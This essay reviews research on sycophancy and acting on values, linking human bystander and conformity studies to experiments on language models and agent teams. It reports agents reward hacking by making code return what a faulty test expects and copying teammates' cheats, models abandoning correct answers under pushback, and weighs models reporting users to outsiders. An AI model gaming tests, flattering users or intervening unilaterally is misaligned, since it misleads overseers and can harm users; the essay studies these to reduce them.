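*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy without an answer key by comparing a model's change of belief with the change consistent with Bayes' rule. This can show that a model changed its belief more than the evidence justified. But consistency is a limited standard, since a model with terrible moral views could revise them consistently.

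Some reasons count on almost any moral view. In the dilemma about breaking a promise to prevent serious harm, for example, a model should reconsider if it learns that the harm is much less likely than it thought, or that breaking the promise would hurt someone it had overlooked. It should also reconsider if the user shows that it gave the opposite verdict in a case with no relevant difference. It may still reach the same conclusion if it can explain why the new point does not change it.

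The user's insistence or seniority is not a reason of this kind. Her distress does not show that she acted rightly either, though it may affect what she should do next. Widespread agreement is harder to assess. If people with very different lives independently reach the same conclusion, the model may well have missed something and should reconsider. But people learn many of their moral views from one another, so even a large majority may reflect far fewer independent judgments than it has members.

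Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes reasons from pressure in a moral dilemma without deciding which side is right. They could write pairs of equally insistent messages, only one of which includes a relevant consideration, and measure whether the model changes its position more in response to that one. People on both sides of the dilemma would decide beforehand which considerations are relevant. For example, people who disagree about when to break a promise could probably still agree that it matters whether the other person has released you from it.

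## Moral courage and acting on a value

Someone can reason well, reach the right conclusion and still not act on it. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those running late. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a stranger, but they were not reliably more likely to help.

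Presumably nearly all of these students believed in helping people in need. Stopping would have taken only a few minutes, and nobody was trying to prevent it. Moral courage also means opposing someone while expecting to be worse off for it, so a person who holds the right value can fail to act on it at more points.

### The steps between noticing and acting

In 1970 Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed that a bystander must complete five steps to help. She has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, work out what to do and then do it. If she had an 80 percent chance of completing each step, she would help only about 33 percent of the time.

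Their experiments show how other people interfere with particular steps. In one, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two others, who were working with the researchers, ignored it. The students seem to have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, which is informational influence at the second step.

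In the other experiment, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were also listening. The students could not see how others were reacting, and many who had not gone for help were visibly upset, so they had probably recognized the emergency. Latané and Darley called this effect diffusion of responsibility, because each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

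More witnesses do not always leave a victim worse off, though. If five listeners each have an independent 31 percent chance of helping, at least one will help 84 percent of the time, about as often as a single listener would.

Anne Halmburger, Anna Baumert and Manfred Schmitt adapted the model to moral courage. The witness must notice the event, see it as wrong, take responsibility, believe that she can act, and accept the personal risk. Suppose a medical student watches a doctor leave a mistake out of a patient's record. She has to spot the omission and realize that it isn't a harmless shortcut. Then she has to decide that speaking up is her job even though a nurse is also there, know what to say, and risk a bad evaluation. Believing that patients deserve the truth helps her most in seeing the omission as wrong, but she may still not know whom to call.

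The steps can happen in a different order. For example, a student who dreads the evaluation may persuade herself that the omission was harmless, so that the last step changes the second.

*Standing-up against moral violations* (Urschler, Fischer and Kessler, 2024) cites evidence that people recognize situations calling for moral courage faster than those calling for ordinary help, such as accidents, and feel more responsible for intervening. This fits a 2011 meta-analysis led by Fischer, which found that the presence of other bystanders reduced helping less when the emergency was dangerous or a perpetrator was present.

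Witnesses can suffer for intervening, but doing nothing can also bring guilt. Urschler and colleagues found partial support for the idea that witnesses accept worse consequences for themselves when a situation is more severe. But they asked people how willing they would be to intervene in imagined situations, and people can be badly wrong about what they would do.

### Predicted and actual defiance

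In 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange showed how wrong people can be when they predict how they and others would respond to an unethical request. At a Dutch university, an experimenter told 149 students about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that an earlier run had made people panic and hallucinate. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recommending the study to friends, without mentioning the risks. Students could report the study to an ethics committee using forms and a mailbox in the room. Another 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they and a typical student would do.

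| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for a typical student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The gap between what people predicted and what the students did may have causes besides cowardice. The people making predictions read a short description that made the ethical problem obvious, which helped them with the first two steps. The students in the room had to recognize the problem while a confident researcher was giving them a writing task. Some may also have assumed that the committee would stop anything dangerous. Scores on personality questionnaires differed little between the students who obeyed and those who refused or reported the study.

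Responsibility can make a large difference to whether people act, even when their values are the same. In a 1975 study on a New York beach, Thomas Moriarty had one researcher leave a radio on a towel and walk away, and another steal it. Nineteen of the 20 sunbathers whom the first researcher had asked to watch his things tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of the 20 he had only asked for a light. The two groups presumably disapproved of theft equally.

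In *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026) used an online game to measure whether people would intervene against someone with power. One player, put in charge by chance, kept $9.40 that he could have shared, took $11.50 from others without justification and excluded some players from any payout. After three other players had stayed silent, participants could send him a message that everyone would see, but he might then exclude them too.

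The researchers also gave people a questionnaire on moral courage, with items such as "I openly question the decisions of authorities or superiors." Across 1,536 plays of the game, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 2.18 times the odds of sending a message. In their fitted model, an average person had about a 35 percent chance of intervening, compared with 54 percent for someone one standard deviation above average. Separate scales for giving help and for punishing peers did not predict intervention, which supports treating moral courage as a distinct trait.

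However, the questionnaire and the game correlated at only 0.24, and the cost of intervening was mostly hypothetical. In four of the six studies, participants knew the other players were fictitious, and no one could win more than $1.25 across all the games. Deceiving participants about the other players had no reliable effect on intervention, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

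### What predicts moral courage

Linda Skitka and her colleagues have studied moral conviction, the sense that an attitude reflects fundamental right and wrong and not just a strong preference. In a 2012 experiment by Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka, students who opposed torture met an apparent majority that supported it. The researchers measured the students' resistance in the group and found that those who reported stronger moral convictions about torture gave way less, both publicly and privately, even after accounting for how strong their attitudes were in other respects.

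People can conform even on moral questions. In 2013 Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins ran a version of Asch's experiment with moral dilemmas, and participants shifted toward majority verdicts that most people would normally reject. This is compatible with evidence that strong moral conviction helps people resist a majority, because people can judge a dilemma without feeling strongly about it.

People with strong moral convictions will, however, resist a majority just as firmly when they are wrong as when they are right. In research from 2005, Skitka and colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions kept a greater distance from those who disagreed, and that groups divided over a moral issue had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it.

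Anger seems to help people act. Halmburger, Baumert and Schmitt staged the theft of a mobile phone in front of participants, and reported in 2015 that anger was more closely linked to intervening than guilt or general mood was. Anger may speed up the second and third steps and make the downsides of intervening seem smaller. It can also lead people to confront the wrong person or intervene badly.

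The evidence on people's confidence in their ability to act is weaker, because much of it is entirely self-reported. In *Moral courage efficacy among medical students* (Michael, Farajev and Karnieli-Miller, 2026), 178 students rated how capable they felt of speaking up. They averaged 3.95 out of 5 for admitting their own mistakes or ignorance, but only 2.63 for confronting others' wrongdoing. Those who had seen more professional conduct around them felt more capable of both, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.43, though students who feel capable may simply see their surroundings more favorably. Empathy had no reliable direct link to either rating, but students with more empathetic attitudes were more confident communicators, who in turn felt more capable of speaking up. The researchers did not observe whether any students did speak up.

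Measures of moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image, also rely on self-report. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer's 2016 meta-analysis of 111 studies found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behavior, and some of that behavior was also self-reported.

Some behavioral evidence supports training. In 1978 Arthur Beaman and colleagues taught students about the bystander experiments. Two weeks later, in an apparently unrelated situation, about 43 percent of them stopped to help a stranger, compared with 25 percent of students who had not had the lesson. The study measured helping rather than moral courage, so it does not show that training prepares people to face serious consequences for acting. But it does suggest that learning about a step where people fail can help them get past it.

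### When another agent's cheating passes

Language models can also fail to follow a rule they have been given. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, AI agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete a task as specified. Agents could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, but those that cheated made the program return whatever the test expected.

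When working alone, 7 percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent overstates the effect of seeing a teammate cheat. The team instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 33 percent of team agents cheated in the first round, before there were any cheats to copy. The agents who later saw cheats were working on problems where someone had already cheated, and those problems may have been easier to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record in advance.

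| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example still had a very large effect, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

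Of the five steps, the acceptance label mainly interferes with seeing the act as wrong. The agents had the rule in their instructions, but the label made breaking it look permissible, much as the calm bystanders made the smoke look harmless. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

Permission cannot fully explain the cheating, because many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The example also gave them a method that worked. Agents copied cheats written by another agent far more often (48 of 84) than cheats written by the researchers (11 of 84), which suggests that the specific code mattered as well as the approval.

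Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but how much depended on where and when they appeared. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. A note above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect.

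These results resemble the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments and of defiant peers in Milgram's, but the warnings also gave a reason. The results do not show that models will speak up unprompted, because Vaid arranged for the honest agents to post the warnings.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

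### When nobody owns the outcome

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines the third step, taking responsibility. It compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

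No agent could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program would have to miss half the cases to stay within budget. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points lower for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most 5 points lower for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points. A model's behavior when working alone, or in a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would do on another task.

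Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had discovered that it missed sick patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, although a team had nine agents who could have done them. In the seizure experiment, having more bystanders could make up for each one's reluctance. Having more agents did not have that effect here, perhaps because the manager had given each programmer a separate piece of the work.

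The table shows the percentage of cases each arrangement caught minus the percentage an ordinary team caught, averaged over the models. The last column adjusts for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
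| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviors account for most of the difference between one agent and a team. When Srinivasan and colleagues added them to the analysis one at a time, testing and discovery together reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 to 16.8 points, and attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. The teams' larger problem therefore seems to have been failing to act on what they found. This is only a statistical breakdown, though, and it depends partly on the order in which the behaviors are added. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap less clearly.

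Giving one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety, and the power to change anyone's code, restored much of a single agent's behavior. The safety document worked differently, apparently by making the agents more cautious. The two worked most reliably together, though they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. Neither telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap on the sepsis task.

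This resembles Moriarty's beach study, where asking one particular person to watch the radio was enough. Someone had settled the third step for both the sunbather and the safety lead, and had also given the safety lead the means to act, so neither needed to become braver or care more. An agent that ignores a fault outside its own module may be following instructions sensibly, since agents that rewrite one another's work whenever they choose would cause other problems.

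### Whether a model can be courageous

A person who reports her manager may lose her job, but it is unclear what a model could lose that would matter to it. In Vaid's experiment, an agent that refused to cheat failed a test, but it had no pay or reputation to lose. When a model refuses, the user often loses out because she does not get what she asked for. Developers might retrain or replace a model that objects too much, but whether that would harm the model depends on whether it has interests, which nobody has settled.

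Telling a model that it could face a negative consequence can still change what it does, as mentioning a performance review did in the fruit vote, though no review existed. Researchers can therefore test how a model responds to a stated consequence without deciding whether it really has anything to lose.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, states that "sometimes being honest requires courage." It asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to and to tell people things they may not want to hear. It calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate people "epistemic cowardice." In the introduction, Anthropic explains that it uses terms normally reserved for humans partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

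That is a reasonable argument for using the word "courage" in training. A model that has learned from many stories about courageous people may generalize better from the word than from a list of rules. As a description, though, "courage" implies that holding firm is hard for the model, which nobody has established. "Acting on a value under pressure" describes what the experiments measure and leaves that question open.

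### Objecting, refusing and going further

Developers have to decide how far a model should go when it acts on a value. It can object, refuse to take part, or intervene, for example by alerting someone outside the conversation or undoing another agent's work.

Both companies clearly want the first two. Anthropic allows Claude to comply with a request while expressing disagreement, and also to decline. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage of the constitution in which Anthropic asks Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector." Claude may keep its reasons to itself but must not secretly do a worse job. Anthropic also asks in the constitution that Claude's actions not contradict its completed reasoning, so Claude would break that rule if it worked out the right answer and then gave the user's preferred one.

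The constitution published in January 2026 also asks Claude to keep its values under persistent pressure and not to go along with other agents, including copies of itself, that are drifting toward harm. It is much more restrictive about intervention, asking Claude to raise concerns with the people it works for and, for now, to essentially rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorization.

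OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version keeps a chain of command, a set of rules for deciding whose instructions apply when they conflict. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. Earlier versions of the Spec also ruled out enforcing morality, for instance by whistleblowing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases.

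The main argument for a model stopping at objection and refusal is that it could be mistaken. It usually knows only what is in its context, cannot check most of it and may be looking at evidence that someone made up to provoke it. It also has far more opportunities to be wrong than any employee. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves serious wrongdoing, and a model recognizes 99 percent of these cases but wrongly suspects 0.1 percent of innocent users. If it reported everyone it suspected, then in a million conversations it would report 99 wrongdoers and about 1,000 innocent people. A mistaken report to the police can do lasting harm, while a mistaken refusal is a nuisance. Research on moral conviction gives another reason for restraint, because conviction makes people firm whether or not they are right.

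Anthropic adds that a model's decisions work more like policies than individual choices, because many people send it similar messages. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it is told to do, just as we would judge a financial adviser more harshly for moving a client's money unasked than for doing so on the client's instructions.

Refusing to take part in harm often does not help the victim. The Dutch students who declined to write the message avoided contributing to the study, but only those who filled in the form tried to stop it. Similarly, a programmer agent that builds its own module carefully does not protect the sepsis patients if the fault is in someone else's module. Refusal can also harm people, and Anthropic warns Claude never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

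The experiments with agents support a middle course, in which people decide beforehand who may intervene and how. The safety lead could rewrite other agents' code because the manager had given it that job. Vaid suggests letting honest agents reverse a decision to accept a cheat. A model given such powers can do more than refuse, and it doesn't have to decide for itself how much authority it has.

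This fails when the person who receives the warning is the one doing wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues ran another experiment in which teams wrote consulting proposals, and they gave one agent authority over ethics, outside the normal line of command. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored better on ethics than a single agent's. A hospital could similarly let an agent contact a patient safety office directly if it finds the sepsis alarms switched off, even if the manager who gave it the task has told it to ignore the problem.

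## How training creates or reduces yielding

Appointing a safety lead changes an agent's situation but not the model. Developers can also change the model, and where they should start depends on which stage of training makes it yield to social pressure.

People learn social behavior partly through imitation and partly through rewards. In a 1965 experiment, Albert Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied him less than the others did, but the difference disappeared when Bandura offered rewards for copying. All the children had learned the behavior by watching, and their expectations of reward or punishment affected whether they copied it.

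Language models go through a roughly similar process. They first learn to reproduce human text, then example replies, and only later are rewarded for replies that people like. A model could therefore learn to yield by imitation, before anyone rewards it for agreeing.

### Rewards for agreement

Most researchers have blamed sycophancy on the rewards used in training. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that chat models tended to repeat users' stated views on politics and philosophy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and found that people, and the scoring models that imitate people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Sharma's team noted that the model they followed through training was already sycophantic before training with rewards began, but later papers have mostly repeated the finding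 about preferences.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In the usual formula for scoring models, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time, agreeing is worth ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. Preference training then balances higher scores against staying close to the earlier model. The ideal result is

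new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the difference in score and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If the model used to agree half the time, it will agree 55 percent of the time when β is 1, but 88 percent of the time when β is 0.1. The same raters can therefore produce a barely noticeable change or a very large one.

The overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how far a change in rewards may push a widely used model. OpenAI first said, according to The Verge, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." It later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the few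 users who tried the model in advance had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test was unlikely to catch the problem. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and the episode shows only that rewards can make sycophancy worse, not where sycophancy usually begins.

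### Testing a model after each stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for that starting point. They chose three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training, and gave each copy three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question during four increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Perez's test measures how often a model takes the user's side on a matter of opinion. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50 percent. The third test combines several ELEPHANT measures of social sycophancy.

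| Test and model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
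| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points.

The different kinds of yielding seem to begin at different stages. Most of the social sycophancy appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to write like assistants. Models gave in to rebuttals most often when they had only learned to predict text. Some of those early reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, though, because such a model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody objects. SmolLM3 had an extra training stage before supervised fine-tuning. After that extra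 stage it gave in only 24.5 percent of the time, but supervised fine-tuning more than doubled that rate.

Yang and colleagues stress that each model had reached at least 85 percent of its final score by the end of supervised fine-tuning. For the opinion test, this figure understates the later change, because the neutral score is 50, not zero. Measured from 50, OLMo 3 had reached only 68 percent of its final tendency to agree. Most of the rest came after preference training, when the developers rewarded the model for solving problems that a computer can check. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that stage. It isn't clear why, since flattering someone does not help to solve such problems.

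### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data encouraged sycophancy, using a direction in each model's activations. We can treat a model's activations at one layer as the coordinates of a point. Texts with a given behavior form one cloud of points, and texts without it form another. The direction runs from the center of one cloud to the center of the other, and a new text's position along it shows which cloud the text resembles more.

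The experiment used 450 prompts. Each described a user with a stated opinion and asked the model a question with two possible answers. The researchers recorded the model's activations once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. They subtracted the second set from the first and averaged the differences to get the direction. Because the two texts in each pair were identical except for the final letter, the topic and the user's life story canceled out.

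They then checked whether the direction affected behavior by adding it to the activations while the models replied to 20 people with mistaken beliefs. This technique is called steering. An AI judge's rating of sycophancy on a 100-point scale rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3.

Finally, they scored samples of the training data with the formula

s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

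where a(x) is the average of the activations for example x, μ is the average for all the training data, v is the direction with its length set to 1, and the dot means projecting one onto the other. A positive score means that an example lies further toward agreement than the average training text.

Neither the supervised fine-tuning data nor the preference data was consistently more sycophantic. Both had an average sycophancy score of 0.025 for SmolLM3. The supervised data scored lower than the preference data for OLMo 3 (0.052 versus 0.066) and higher for Tülu 3 (0.014 versus 0.001). But supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

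The number of examples is a poor guide to their influence. Preference training works on the difference between a preferred reply and a rejected one, and the preferred replies scored higher on average for all three models, as the usual explanation predicts. The direction may also measure more than sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets contained many invented characters and words such as "glad" and "fun," so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. Yang and colleagues treat the scores as suggestive, not as proof of a cause.

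Another reason not to apply these results to the largest commercial models is that much of the fine-tuning data for the three open models was written by larger models that had already gone through preference training. The open models may therefore have learned sycophancy by imitating models that had learned it from rewards. Yang and colleagues found that one collection of human preferences scored lower than either kind of training data, but that collection may not resemble the data that the large companies use.

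These companies do not release copies of their models from each stage of training, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them. The evidence does show that preference training is not always the main cause. The wrong reward could still make a model much more sycophantic, as apparently happened at OpenAI. Developers therefore need to check the example replies as well as the ratings.

### How an opinion changes the answer

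Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed a user's opinion through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They focused on attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Llama 3.1 8B, their main example, has 1,024 heads.

The model answered each multiple-choice question twice, first with no opinion from the user and then after the user had named a wrong answer. The researchers kept only the questions on which the user's opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer or attention head at a time. If this restored the right answer, the copied part had been carrying the user's influence.

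In Llama, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the answer did not become fixed until layer 17. A few early attention heads carried most of the opinion, and copying the output of four of them reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent.

Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element." Only four were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative, and some of the other heads then seemed to suppress the model's original answer. A remedy that works when users state an opinion may therefore do little when they only express doubt.

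Seven of the assistant's ten most influential opinion heads were already in the top ten when Llama had only learned to predict text. Later training more than doubled the effect of the assistant's ten heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that a head fully restores the original answer. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. This suggests that text prediction creates the mechanism and later training strengthens it. Chen and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of the model, so their result does not show whether training on examples or training with rewards was responsible.

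### A direction for giving in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in. They asked eight models trivia questions, then pushed back with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a report that other people disagreed. They found the direction using questions on which a model gave in to some kinds of pushback but not others.

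They tested each direction on questions they had not used to calculate it. The score in the table is the probability that the direction ranks a random capitulation above a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Before collecting data, they decided that a direction needed a score of at least 0.70 to be usable.

| Model | Direction's score | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
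|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. When the researchers removed the direction from Qwen2.5 7B's activations, the share of right answers the model abandoned fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent on the questions used for that test, so nearly three quarters of the capitulation remained. Removing the direction from Llama 3.1 8B had no reliable effect, and the researchers skipped this test on Qwen2.5 14B to stay within their budget.

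The direction may partly identify the type of pushback. Each question received only one message of each type, so every comparison between giving in and holding firm also compared two types of message. Qwen2.5 7B was much more likely to give in to simple doubt than to an emotional appeal, so a direction that only distinguished the two would have predicted some of its capitulations. Aamir and Bin Adil found a sign of this problem in the model's first layer, where many heads seemed to predict whether it would give in, even though that layer has done too little processing to represent such a decision. It is therefore too early to conclude that a distinct tendency to capitulate appears at a certain model size.

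The last two columns are more useful for judging selectivity. The largest Qwen model gave up almost as many of its right answers as the smallest, but it corrected more than six times the share of its wrong ones. The user never supplied the correct answer, so the larger model probably corrected more because it knew more and could find the right answer on a second attempt.

### Training a model to ignore opinions

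In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested an early remedy that used synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program or another model generates. In their examples, an invented person gave an opinion about a claim and then asked whether the claim was true, and the opinion was unrelated to the right answer. After a short round of fine-tuning, Google's models were about 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to repeat a user's view on questions without a correct answer, and their scores on ordinary knowledge tests hardly changed.

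These examples reward a model for ignoring what the user thinks and give it no practice in recognizing a user who knows better.

Consistency training is similar but does not require an answer key. The developer records a model's reply to a plain question, adds something to the question that might bias the model, such as the user's guess, and trains the model to give the same reply. James Chua and colleagues reported in 2024 that doing this with one type of bias reduced biased reasoning in GPT-3.5 Turbo by 86 percent on new tasks. It also reduced the effect of other types of bias by an average of 37 percent, so the model had learned more than how to resist one phrase.

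The drawback of consistency training is that the original reply may be wrong. If a model says that 1900 was a leap year and the user suggests it was not, the training still rewards the model for repeating its mistake. The method is much better suited to information that should never affect the answer, such as the user's mood when she asks about a date, than to information that is only sometimes irrelevant.

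### Training on good and bad persuasion

Another approach is to train models on both misleading and corrective persuasion. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Bryan Tan and colleagues introduced DuET-PD, a test in which a simulated user argues with a model for three turns. The user tries to mislead the model if its first answer is right and to correct it if that answer is wrong. The questions cover general knowledge and safety. GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 55.85 to 27.32 percent after three turns of misleading arguments, according to *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), an article from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency behind the work.

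The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies and needs no separate scoring model. One version, Resist-only DPO, trained the model only to reject misleading arguments. The other, Holistic DPO, also trained it to accept valid corrections.

On the safety questions, the original model's accuracy fell from 72 percent to 4 percent after three turns of misleading arguments. After resist-only training, the model gave up only 0.67 percent of its right answers, but it also accepted only 1.22 percent of corrections.

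After Holistic training, the model accepted 70 percent of corrections. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent to 76.5 percent after misleading arguments, a loss of about 14 percent of its right answers. Subtracting this loss from the share of corrections accepted, as *Wavering Oracles* does, gives the Holistic model a selectivity score of about 56 points and the Resist-only model less than one. Tan and colleagues also found that Holistic training built up resistance more gradually as they added data, so a developer who stopped early would get less of the benefit.

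This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because it measures both kinds of change. But the published results of the training come from one small model on safety questions, where it could do well, and look selective, by learning to move toward the safer answer without weighing the arguments. Researchers could test for this by giving it strong arguments for a wrong answer and weak arguments for a right one, then seeing which it followed. The training also differs from McGuire's inoculation, in which students saw only attacks on beliefs that were supposed to be true.

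### Steering and character training

Steering changes a model's activations while the model is running, so a developer can switch it on without retraining. Subtracting a direction instead of adding it can also reduce sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the judge's sycophancy rating by 11 points for OLMo 3. The drops of about 6 points for SmolLM3 and 5 for Tülu 3 could have been due to chance. The replies remained coherent, and the largest drop in coherence was 3 points out of 100, for Tülu 3.

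Switching off attention heads had a larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off a single opinion head raised the model's accuracy by as much as 44 points on questions where the user's wrong opinion had misled it. When the user gave no opinion, accuracy fell by no more than 6 points. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads, which would make this method harder to use.

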